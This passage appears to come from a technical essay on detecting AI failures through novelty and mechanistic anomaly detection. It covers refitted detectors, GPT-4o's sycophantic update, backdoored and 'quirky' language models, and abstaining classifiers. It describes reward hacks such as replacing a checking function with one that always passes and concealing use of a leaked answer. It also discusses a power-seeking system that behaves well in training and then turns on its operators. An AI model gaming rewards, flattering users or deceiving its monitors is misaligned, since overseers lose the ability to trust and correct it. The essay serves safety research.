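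Meanwhile the model's honest solutions are changing too, as it learns new methods and adopts a different style. A detector fitted to old solutions will raise more and more false alarms, which gives engineers a good reason to refit it on recent ones. They typically have no labels, so they assume that nearly all recent solutions are honest and set the threshold to flag a small share $\alpha$ of them. But if a share $f$ of those solutions contain the exploit, the flagged exploits cannot outnumber all the flagged solutions. Therefore $f\times\text{catch rate}\le\alpha$, or

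$$\text{catch rate}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{f}.$$

This limit holds for every detector, however good its features, as long as new exploits resemble those in the data it was fitted to. The table shows what happens with $\alpha = 1\%$ if one solution in 1,000 initially contains the exploit and each round of training doubles the exploit's odds.

| Rounds of training | Solutions with the exploit | Highest possible catch rate after refitting |
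|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32% |
| 7 | 11% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 51% | 2.0% |
| 13 | 89% | 1.1% |

By round 13, the refitted detector flags exploits about as rarely as it flags solutions in general. It may flag them even less often, because honest solutions are now unusual and could account for most of the alarms. A detector still fitted to the solutions from round 0 would not have this limit, even with the same features and the same exploit, so the choice of reference data alone determines whether the detector can work.

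The doubling is only an assumption, and real training may be faster or slower, but the speed matters less than the order of events. A detector refitted every week can still catch an exploit that takes months to spread, provided someone investigates the first alarms while the exploit is rare. If the detector is refitted only after the exploit has taken over, it will never flag it.

Each of the methods above uses a different reference. Polynomaly uses a trusted agent, so it needs one that is good enough at the task for the comparison to make sense. InfoRM uses the model from before reinforcement learning, which cannot have picked up hacks from that training but can have other faults. Its answers may also become a poor guide to normal behavior after the model being trained has spent a long time learning new skills. The groups in TRACE use the agent's current behavior, which is always up to date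 but offers no protection once most of the group is cheating.

Engineers could have a person check recent solutions before adding them to the reference data. This would let the detector adapt to honest changes without starting to treat the exploit as normal, but it would take regular work, and the reviewers could miss hacks like Claude's three successful heuristics. A precaution that takes less work is to keep the old detector running alongside the refitted one. If the old detector raises alarms more and more often while the refitted one does not, the system's behavior has changed, and someone can look at a sample to see whether it has improved or is cheating.

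Engineers can also test the reward without defining normal behavior. In what Wang and colleagues call evaluator stress tests, engineers alter a system's answers during training and observe how the score changes. Some alterations affect only the formatting, while others damage the content. If the score changes a lot with formatting and hardly at all with content, recent gains in the reward probably came from gaming it. The test doesn't depend on how common an exploit is, but engineers must choose which alterations to try, so it is best suited to weaknesses they already suspect.

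### Flattery in everyday conversations

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

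The failure occurred in ordinary conversations, so an alarm on users' prompts would have detected nothing unusual. An alarm on individual replies would also have struggled, because the old model sometimes flattered users too. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the old model's replies contained flattery and that the update raised this to 40%. An alarm that flagged all flattery would have had a 10% false-alarm rate on the old model's replies, far too high for most uses. Over a batch of 1,000 replies, however, flattery would appear about 400 times instead of 100, a difference of more than 30 standard deviations.

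A batch test of this kind works only if it measures flattery. A general measure of change could easily miss it, and Wang and colleagues give a sycophantic tone as an example of a shift that barely raises a KL penalty. In the made-up example, the increase from 10% to 40% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.3 nats per reply. Ordinary improvements to a model could cause a much larger change, so an engineer who looked only at the total would see nothing unusual.

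OpenAI's routine evaluations did not reveal the problem. No deployment test specifically tracked sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the update. Like the new reward signal, that trial roughly measured whether users were pleased, so it was poorly suited to detecting that pleasing them had become the problem. Some expert testers did report that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They could compare it with what they knew of earlier versions, which the update had not changed, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

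## Looking for unusual internal reasons instead of unusual inputs

An alarm that compares inputs or answers with earlier ones can miss a failure when both look ordinary. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the center, proposed comparing how a model arrives at its outputs instead. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags an output that a model produced by an unusual internal route, whether or not the input was unusual. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

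Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras. An AI system predicts what the cameras will show if someone carries out a given plan, and its owners want plans that keep the diamond safe. In the trusted examples, the picture hardly changes from one frame to the next because the cameras record light reflected off a diamond that stays in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames, the predicted pictures look the same, so an alarm that inspected them would not sound. But the old explanation for the steady picture no longer holds, because the diamond did not stay in place.

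### The formal setup

The setup has a function $f$, a trusted dataset $D$ and a new input $x^*$. The function combines the model with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted data, $f(x)$ varies around its average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$. The question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same reasons that explain the variation on $D$. If little of it does, the output is anomalous.

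Christiano points out that a model may act anomalously on an innocuous input from $D$ and normally on an outlier. For example, a model behaves normally when it uses its usual method to add numbers larger than any it has seen. In principle, an alarm for unusual internal reasons could catch an in-support failure without flagging harmless new inputs.

No one has yet defined "explanation" precisely enough to build the full test, but Christiano describes it for a simple case. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for several separate reasons, and reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the trusted cases. The designers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones together account for at most a share $\varepsilon$. Any set of reasons $S$ that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The test finds the set that explains the new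 case worst:

$$\min_{S:\;\sum_{k\in S}p_k\,\ge\,1-\varepsilon}\;\big(\text{share of the effect on } x^* \text{ that } S \text{ explains}\big).$$

The alarm sounds if this value is low.

Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 9.99% guards stopped a thief, and in 0.01% someone tampered with the cameras. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, an allowed set of reasons must include the first two but can leave out tampering. If guards stop a thief in the new case, every allowed set explains the result. If someone tampers with the cameras, the set without tampering explains none of the result, and the alarm sounds. Tampering is as rare here as the failures in the best-of-n example, one in 10,000, and the alarm catches it even if the input and the picture look normal.

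The drawback is that harmless reasons can be as rare as harmful ones. In Christiano's extreme case, a billion harmless reasons are equally common and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. The test can leave out any one of them, so it can't distinguish any of them from tampering. He thinks this problem is manageable, for example by making $\varepsilon$ smaller.

Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, gave a more optimistic estimate in an interview with Filan (2023). He suggested that with a million clean samples, an alarm could flag every mechanism absent from them and still have a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. That is about right for any single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can cause a much higher rate. If 10,000 of the million samples each use a mechanism that no other sample uses, about 1% of new samples will use one that the dataset lacks.

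### From explanations to working detectors

The simplest practical detector is a feature-distance detector fitted to a model's activations on the trusted inputs. Like other such detectors, it is weak when the features omit the relevant object, as they may have omitted the coin in CoinRun. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about the center's research, Eric Neyman adds that such a method might work if anomalies are a linear function of the activations, but that they may not be. The center hopes to find features that causally explain the model's good performance, such as a product of three activations, and look for outliers in those features.

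*Attribution* detectors are closer to the original idea. They estimate how much the model's answer would change if some internal part, such as an attention head (a component that moves information between words), took its average value. They compare these effects with those on trusted inputs. Two inputs can produce similar activations but depend on different parts of the network for their answers, and attribution might reveal that.

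### Tests on "quirky" language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such detectors on models they had trained themselves. The models learned to answer correctly if a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. For addition problems, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Other tasks included comparing the populations of cities and judging the sentiment of a text.

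The trusted data consisted of easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other names from each group. A good detector therefore had to accept hard questions with new Alice-like names but flag those with Bob-like names. The table gives the AUROC for tasks on which both models learned the two behaviors. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
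|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The population result for Llama is hard to interpret because the correct answers shifted almost completely from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones. The sentiment result is a clearer failure because the average detector did about as well as guessing, even though the models had learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

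Across all tasks, detection using the Mahalanobis distance between activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The best attribution detector averaged 0.85 and 0.73, so it was not clearly better. If the scores for Alice and Bob followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 would catch about 36% of Bob's answers at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Detectors also tended to fail together. Across tasks and layers of Mistral, the results of two activation detectors had a correlation of 0.97, so using both would add little. The correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60, but simply combining the two types did not improve performance.

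When Bob's rule gave the right answer, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did slightly better (0.83) than when the rule gave a wrong one (0.79). The detector could therefore flag a correct answer that the model may have reached by a faulty rule, which is what Christiano's proposal calls for. But it may only have detected Bob-like names, which never appeared in the trusted data. Most tasks were easier for the detectors when Johnston and colleagues used just one name for each group.

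They also tested "offline" detectors, which could use the whole unlabelled test set. The best averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. EleutherAI, where two of the three researchers work, had likewise found in its earlier *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that detectors did better when they evaluated whole batches. Offline detection suits low-stakes uses, where engineers can collect failures and gradually improve the alarm, but in high-stakes uses the alarm has to catch the first failure. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be effective when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

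EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* described the Llama results as discouraging because the detectors did not reliably flag the model even when it was "unambiguously quirky." EleutherAI made this research a lower priority until someone had a substantially new idea.

### Changing the parameters slightly

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test how a model responds to small changes in its parameters instead of comparing activations. They make a series of random changes (1,000 for language models and 2,000 for image models) that keep the model close to the original. After each change, they measure the model's loss, or how improbable it now considers a given answer, on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, they use the original model's own answer as the target.

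If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, a change that damages it should raise both losses. Photos that a model recognises as airplanes by their wings should therefore move together. A photo that it labels "airplane" because of a hidden mark should not move with them. The basic score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples:

$$A(x^*)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z;w),\;\ell(x^*,\hat y;w)\big),$$

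where $w$ stands for the changed parameters, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the original answer. A low score sets off the alarm.

Most of the tests used *backdoors*, hidden behaviors trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Christiano had recommended them as a test because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor which leaves normal performance intact must depend mainly on directions in parameter space that hardly affect normal answers. They checked this in a network of about 12,500 parameters. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) on clean images, and 1,605 on images with the trigger.

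The results on language models were very good. On a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma with a simple trigger phrase, the AUROC was at least 0.999. When the trigger was a biography identifying the user as a software engineer, it was 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method and 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. On a model built to be hard for activation-based detectors, it was 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best competing method. If the scores for normal inputs and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 means catching about 90% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate.

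For image backdoors, the team used a score that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. These figures use the best threshold for each detector, chosen with hindsight. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the team's method scored 0.63 and the rival 0.59.

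The language tests were easier in one respect than the problem Christiano described, because the hidden behavior was always the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter would also have caught. A test on quirky addition is more relevant because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly on that test. But simple detectors had already done so on addition, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and this version of the method compared all the test inputs with one another. Keenan and colleagues report no test on quirky sentiment, where the earlier detectors failed.

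The method was only competitive as a novelty detector. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on similar-looking new images, its best AUROC was 86.5%, compared with 88.0% for plain softmax confidence and 90.6% for the best rival. This is not surprising if networks often process unfamiliar images the same way as familiar ones.

The method is also slow. On Gemma, it took about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method to check the inputs it flags. That would reduce false alarms, but their method would never see any failure that the faster detector missed.

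### New problems need new solutions

A clever success can be as unusual as a failure. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, and the AI system then stops its first robber. The diamond is safe for a reason that doesn't appear in the trusted data, so the alarm may treat the defence like tampering. Christiano acknowledges this problem in an appendix. Vaniver, a commenter on the forum version, thought this was the typical case. A new drug can't cure a cancer "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured that cancer before.

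Christiano, who posts there as paulfchristiano (2022), replied that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, that they are healthy, but may *be* healthy for any reason. To separate the two, he suggested using more than one sensor, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Xu gave Filan a numerical example. Suppose the diamond is present in half the training cases, so each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would report it in 25% of cases, but they do so in about 50% because the diamond affects both. The alarm should check whether this common cause also explains why the sensors agree in the new case. It does if the AI system has stopped a robber, but not if someone has tampered with each sensor separately.

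In the forum post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former researcher at the center doubts that this can be made to work and expects constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. The post also examines a newer version of the reply, which leaves out parts of a plan and checks whether the cameras would then contradict each other. Half-finished tampering would make them disagree, while half of an honest defence normally would not. But if the robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI system is protecting them, leaving out half of that protection also makes them disagree, so the alarm would flag an honest plan. According to the post, the center accepts this as a weakness and has no solution.

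False alarms matter less if someone can review them. Christiano suggests that flagging unfamiliar situations and having people supervise the system in them may be enough to detect deception.

### Misbehavior for the usual reason

The trusted data define what is normal, so if a system misbehaved throughout training, its later misbehavior may have the usual reasons and go undetected. A detector can likewise treat an exploit that spread during training as normal. The allowance $\varepsilon$ in Christiano's test covers a small amount of misbehavior, but raising it also lets the test leave out more of the good reasons, which causes more false alarms.

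Keenan and colleagues found that when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attacks, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the basic score and from almost 1.00 to 0.88 for a version that groups images by class. The decline is gradual, but a habit the model has always had could affect far more than 5% of the data. The former researcher thinks it is probably impossible to collect data that are both varied enough and free of misaligned behavior.

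Deception raises a related problem. A system that wants power might behave well in training because this helps it get power later, then turn on its operators once it can succeed. The former researcher argues that its reason is the same both times, since it always does whatever helps it gain power. Filan put a similar case to Xu, in which a system checks every day, as part of its normal reasoning, whether it is day 50, and tries to take over when it is.

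Xu replied that the check gave the same result on every day of training. Any explanation of the good behavior has to include that fact, so the explanation fails when the result changes. Christiano similarly told a commenter that one can replace the system's decision with the constant answer "tell the truth" and still explain all the trusted data, but not the later lie. This reply seems sound if the decision was constant, but it would not cover a system that had already committed small betrayals in training. This approach also makes the alarm very sensitive, and Xu conceded that a system trained before 2024 might set it off just by seeing the new year.

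A model can also make an ordinary mistake for its usual internal reasons. The colour-based classifier that labels a white dog a cat and the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin are both doing what they did in training. An alarm that detects only unusual internal reasons would probably miss both.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Ramana Kumar raised a similar possibility: the model's own concept of a stable object might fit every training case and later fail. Christiano doubted that this could happen while the diamond still appeared safe on camera. He was much less worried about models that simply make wrong predictions, because developers can retrain them on the new data. That is reasonable for his purpose of detecting tampering that the model in some sense knows about, but it leaves many blind spots outside the proposal.

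### Whether anyone can find the explanations

Christiano considers finding explanations difficult and sees a good chance that it will prove impossible. Another essay, the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, asks whether two mechanisms can always be told apart in a reasonable amount of time. Its hardest example is Fermat's test for prime numbers, which checks whether

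$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

for a randomly chosen number $a$. Every prime $n$ passes, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whichever $a$ one picks. The smallest is $561 = 3\times 11\times 17$. Someone who knew only this test might search for a number that passes it and also has some property that is rare among primes. The search could well return a Carmichael number, and the searcher would have no way to tell.

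Better tests exist, but mathematicians did not find them until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from Fermat's test. The essay gives about a 20% chance that all distinct mechanisms can be told apart well enough to rule out tampering. If they can't, better interpretability tools would not solve the problem, because there might be no efficient way to recognise tampering even with full access to the model. Developers would need some other protection, such as sensors secure enough that tampering with them is harder than doing the task honestly.

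The former researcher's more basic worry is that nobody knows what any of the planned algorithms would look like. Working detectors avoid this problem by measuring distances or correlations without finding an explanation. They therefore lack the guarantee Christiano hoped for, and engineers can learn how well they work only by testing them on known failures.

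## What share of failures novelty detection could catch

The number of failures a novelty alarm could catch depends partly on which failures count as novel. Daniel Dewey's forum post *My understanding of the alignment problem* describes two ways that training can produce harmful models. In "evaluation breakdown", a model's behavior becomes too sophisticated for its evaluators to understand, so the model can score well by hiding bad outcomes. In "high-level distribution shift", a model encounters situations unlike those it trained on. Dewey wrote in the comments that if a model misbehaves in use, it usually either behaved that way in training without anyone noticing or never trained on a similar enough situation.

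A commenter named Richard objected that any catastrophe would then be a distribution shift by definition, since the agent caused no catastrophes in training. Richard also argued that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the idea doesn't narrow anything down. One example was a model that stays in the same environment but grows more intelligent during training, until it realizes it could turn on its operators. Dewey replied that this case still fits, because either the evaluators can't recognize the new behavior as harmful or it appears in situations that training never included.

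Dewey's division is useful for finding gaps in training, but an alarm on inputs can only help with the second kind of misbehavior. In the first kind, the model misbehaves on ordinary training inputs. Those inputs are part of the alarm's reference data, so it will flag similar ones about as rarely as any others. In Richard's example, the inputs may not change, because the change is in the model. Reward hacking mostly belongs to the first kind and goal misgeneralization to the second.

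Even the second kind includes cases that an alarm could easily miss. Dewey calls these shifts "high-level" because the basic structure of the domain stays the same, which is also why the model remains competent. For example, a model might start committing fraud once it can get away with it. Its invoices and emails might look much as they did before.

One answer to Richard's complaint that everything shifts is to count only the shifts that matter for the task. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a familiar object against a new background. A network that classifies scenes should treat this picture as novel, but a network that identifies objects should not. But this rule is based on what the designers wanted the network to use. If an object classifier has learned to rely on backgrounds without anyone noticing, an alarm that follows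 the rule will ignore the change that causes the failure.

### The most that an alarm could catch

Suppose failures make up a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs, and an alarm flags a share $\alpha$ of those inputs. The catch rate of any such alarm is at most $\min(1,\alpha/\varepsilon)$, the same limit that applies to refitted detectors. If novelty and failure are unrelated, the catch rate is only about $\alpha$.

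This ceiling matters mainly when failures are common. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and only one failure in 10,000 inputs, the ceiling is 100% and an unrelated alarm would catch 1% of failures on average, so almost any result is possible. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark with more frequent failures, on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. If engineers fitted an alarm to each model's own behavior on that benchmark and set it to flag 1%, it could in principle catch all of DeepSeek-V3's exploits but at most about 7% of R1-Zero's.

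A higher $\alpha$ raises the maximum share of failures that can be caught, but it also causes more false alarms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a detector for reward tampering that examines ten statistics of the reward, such as its average, its trend and the number of sudden jumps. Its threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores in the training data, so it flags a tenth of that data. If half of the data contained tampering, the detector would catch at most a fifth of the cases.

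Real alarms can catch far fewer failures than the ceiling allows. On clean images, the runway alarm caught only about a fifth of the network's errors, though it could have caught as many as about 95%.

The ceiling applies to failures as they occur in ordinary data. An optimizer can select more of the failures that the alarm misses, which can reduce the catch rate to zero. The density-ratio bound limits how often an optimizer returns failures, but not what share of them an alarm catches.

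### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose half of all failures occur on inputs that are obviously outside the support, 30% on new combinations of familiar features, and 20% on in-support inputs that look ordinary. These shares and the catch rates below are invented, though the 40% catch rate for new combinations lies between the 33% and 54% that the component-based detector achieved in its two tests.

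| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Catch rate | Caught, as a share of all failures | Share of the failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the support | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 6% |
| New combination | 30% | 40% | 12% | 45% |
| In-support | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 49% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

An alarm that catches 60% of failures sounds useful. But suppose the optimizer gains nothing from the failures that the alarm catches, and next time returns each kind in proportion to how often it got through. The new mix is the last column of the table, and the catch rate becomes

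$$0.06\times 0.95+0.45\times 0.40+0.49\times 0.01\approx 0.24 .$$

After another round of the same selection, the detector catches 15% of failures, and by the tenth round it catches under 2%, although it is as good as before. The share would fall immediately if the optimizer could return an identical copy of a failure that had already passed the detector, and would not fall at all if the optimizer's reward did not depend on the alarm. Evidence from deliberate attacks is discouraging. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) notes that Carlini and Wagner studied ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples and got past all of them.

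The result also depends heavily on the starting mix of failures. If only 10% were outside the support and 60% were in-support, the same detector would catch 22% in the first round instead of 60%. Estimating the true share therefore requires knowing how real failures divide among these kinds, as well as how good the detector is.

### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

Some theorems do limit errors on arbitrary inputs if the classifier may decline to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a yes-or-no classifier that learns from $n$ labelled examples drawn from the training distribution, then receives $n$ unlabelled test inputs. An adversary who knows the classifier, the training data and the whole algorithm may choose those inputs freely.

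Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$ in the usual way. It then looks for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a small share of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every test input on which the two disagree and searches again among the inputs that remain. It stops when it finds no such classifier.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, two limits then hold for every possible set of test inputs. The classifier accepts and misclassifies at most a share $r$ of them, and it rejects at most a share $r$ of fresh ordinary inputs, where

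$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of possible classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. With $d = 10$, a million training examples and $\delta = 1\%$, $r$ is about 2%.

The limit on errors holds because the correct rule is one of the possible rivals. It agrees with $h$ on the training data, so if $h$ were wrong on too many accepted inputs, the algorithm would find a rival and continue. The limit on false alarms holds because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and new ordinary inputs resemble the training examples.

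This protects against some in-support failures that an ordinary novelty detector would miss. In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on eight lower-case handwritten letters. They found one image of each letter that it misread and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. Each copy looked ordinary alone, but the batch contained far too many of them. SelectiveNet, a classifier that decides whether to abstain without using the unlabelled test images, had an error rate of 77% on this test. A simplified version of the new method, which learned to tell the test images from the training images, had low error and false-rejection rates at a suitable threshold. In a second experiment, where half of the test images were capital letters, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.8%, and almost all the images it rejected were capitals.

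The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The correct answer for each input is the same in training and in use.
- The family of classifiers contains the correct rule. If its best member is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and false rejections both stay below about $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, or 3.5% when $\eta = 1\%$.
- The unlabelled test inputs are available before the algorithm decides which to reject.
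- Some procedure can find the classifier in the family that best fits any given data, which is computationally hard even for many simple families.

A large neural network may also have a VC dimension greater than the number of training examples. In that case $r$ exceeds 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee allows some errors. If $r$ is 2%, a batch of a million inputs could contain 20,000 accepted mistakes, any one of which might be catastrophic. There is also no fixed limit on how many test inputs the classifier rejects, and it may reject all of them if they have nothing in common with the training data. The algorithm also has to examine each new batch, so the guarantee doesn't cover an optimizer that searches against a fixed rejection rule after the algorithm has finished.

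For reward hacking, the theorem's most serious gap is that it defines "correct" by the training labels. If those labels came from a flawed reward, the theorem guarantees agreement with that reward. The theorem fits goal misgeneralization better. When two rules fit all the training data but disagree on many new inputs, the algorithm rejects the inputs where they disagree, as long as both rules are in its family.

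### Later work on abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a fixed price $c$ on each abstention and charge 1 for each error. Their method chooses where to abstain by minimising the worst loss that any rule consistent with the training data could produce. The expected loss per input is at most

$$c\cdot\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}+\frac{2d\,\log_2(3n)}{n},$$

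where the total variation distance $\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}$ runs from 0, if training and test distributions are identical, to 1, if they don't overlap.

If the density ratio never exceeds $k$, another version of the bound drops the first term and multiplies the second by $k$. With $d = 10$ and a million examples, this limits the expected loss to about 4.3% for best-of-100. For best-of-10,000 the limit is above 100%, so the first version gives the better bound. The total variation distance is then about 0.999, and the guaranteed loss is roughly that of abstaining on every input. These figures assume that the optimizer's choices don't depend on which examples the classifier was trained on. For an adversary who does know those examples, Kalai and Kanade prove a similar bound that replaces the total variation distance with the share of inputs the adversary altered.

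Computation is another obstacle. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compare learners that can reject individual inputs with learners that can only accept or reject a whole test set. They prove that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient method for one task yields an efficient method for the other, even though rejecting whole sets looks easier. Both tasks are hard even when the correct boundary is flat, and an efficient solution would also solve a problem in learning theory that had long been open when they wrote. For flat boundaries, the difficulty goes away if the learner can get the correct label of any point it chooses in the training distribution's support before it sees the test inputs. This suggests that developers may gain more from choosing well which inputs to label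 during training than from improving the detector they use afterwards.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the idea to policies that act over many steps. Their learner receives an expert's situations and actions from a training environment, but only the situations from the test environment. It picks one policy that fits the training data and uses a few others that also fit as "validators". In the version for deterministic policies, the learner follows its policy until at least one validator would act differently, then stops.

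A small number of validators is enough because of a symmetry argument. If $K$ validators and one further policy are drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that the further policy disagrees with the learner before any validator does is at most $1/(K+1)$. With 99 validators, an unseen policy, which could be the expert's own, would disagree first at most 1% of the time. The full proof extends this to a guarantee for every policy in the pool. The amount of data needed does not grow with the number of steps if the total cost of a run stays bounded.

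In CoinRun, such a learner would ideally stop before passing the coin, at the point where "go right" and "go to the coin" called for different moves. But someone would first have to record an expert playing levels with moved coins. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the learner stops, so it is useful only where stopping is safe.

### How familiar some known failures were

For many documented failures, whether the input counts as familiar depends on which of the four senses is used. Several of the examples below come from *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which combines reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets. Another comes from *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), which describes models that exploit a loophole, such as a prompt that leaks the correct answer, while writing out plausible reasoning that conceals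 the exploit.

For reward hacks, the table classifies the model's answer or actions, because the tasks were ordinary. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so those rows all count as inside the support. Experiments inform the feature entries for the capital letters, the coin and the padded answer. Most of the other entries are judgments based on the researchers' descriptions of the failures.

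| Failure | Inside the support? | High density? | Close in features? | Ordinary to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of a misread letter (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Practically | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Capitals shown to a lower-case classifier (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes |
| Coin in the middle of a level (Trinh and colleagues) | No | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
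| Cheese away from the corner, if one training level in 10,000 had this (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Yes | No | Not measured | Yes |
| Answer padded with good wishes (Miao and colleagues) | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Heuristic program that passes every test (Gabor and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear | Not measured | Partly |
| Plausible reasoning that hides the use of a leaked answer (*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*) | Yes | Probably | Not measured | Yes |
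| Recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives (Quan and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear | Not measured | Mostly |
| Checking function replaced by one that always passes (Quan and colleagues) | Yes | Probably not | Not measured | No |
| Time limit changed instead of the code being fixed (Quan and colleagues) | Yes | Probably | Not measured | Yes |
| Wordle answer read from a file, followed by invented guesses (Quan and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear | Not measured | The guesses, but not the file access |

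An alarm that sounded only outside the support would catch two of these eleven failures, the capital letters and the moved coin. Alarms based on density or features might catch several more. These examples illustrate different mechanisms and are not a random sample, so the proportions in the table don't estimate how common each kind of failure is.

### The nearest measurements

A search found no study that directly measures the share of reward hacking or goal misgeneralization that novelty detection catches. The closest figures come from robotics. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested alarms on five tasks, including sorting blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They provoked failures by changing conditions such as the sizes of the blocks or the starting position of the chair.

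Their alarm sounds only when two scores are both high over a short period. The first measures novelty. A small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs, and tends to copy them badly on unfamiliar ones. The second measures how widely the robot's possible next actions are scattered. The alarm caught 72% of failures and wrongly flagged 16% of successful runs with one way of setting the thresholds, and caught 91% and wrongly flagged 35% with another. When either score alone could set off the alarm, it caught nearly all failures at best, but wrongly flagged most of the successful runs.

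These rates probably overstate how well the same alarm would catch an agent with a wrong goal, because clumsy failures tend to raise both scores, while competent pursuit of the wrong goal may raise neither. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes a similar distinction and uses a separate detector for each kind of failure. One detects erratic behavior from changes in the robot's planned actions over time. The other uses a vision-language model to judge the robot's progress and detect when it consistently takes actions that don't solve the task.

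### Estimates for reward hacking

A single percentage for reward hacking would mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking, which include exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests and manipulating a program's runtime environment. The share caught depends just as much on what the novelty detector inspects.

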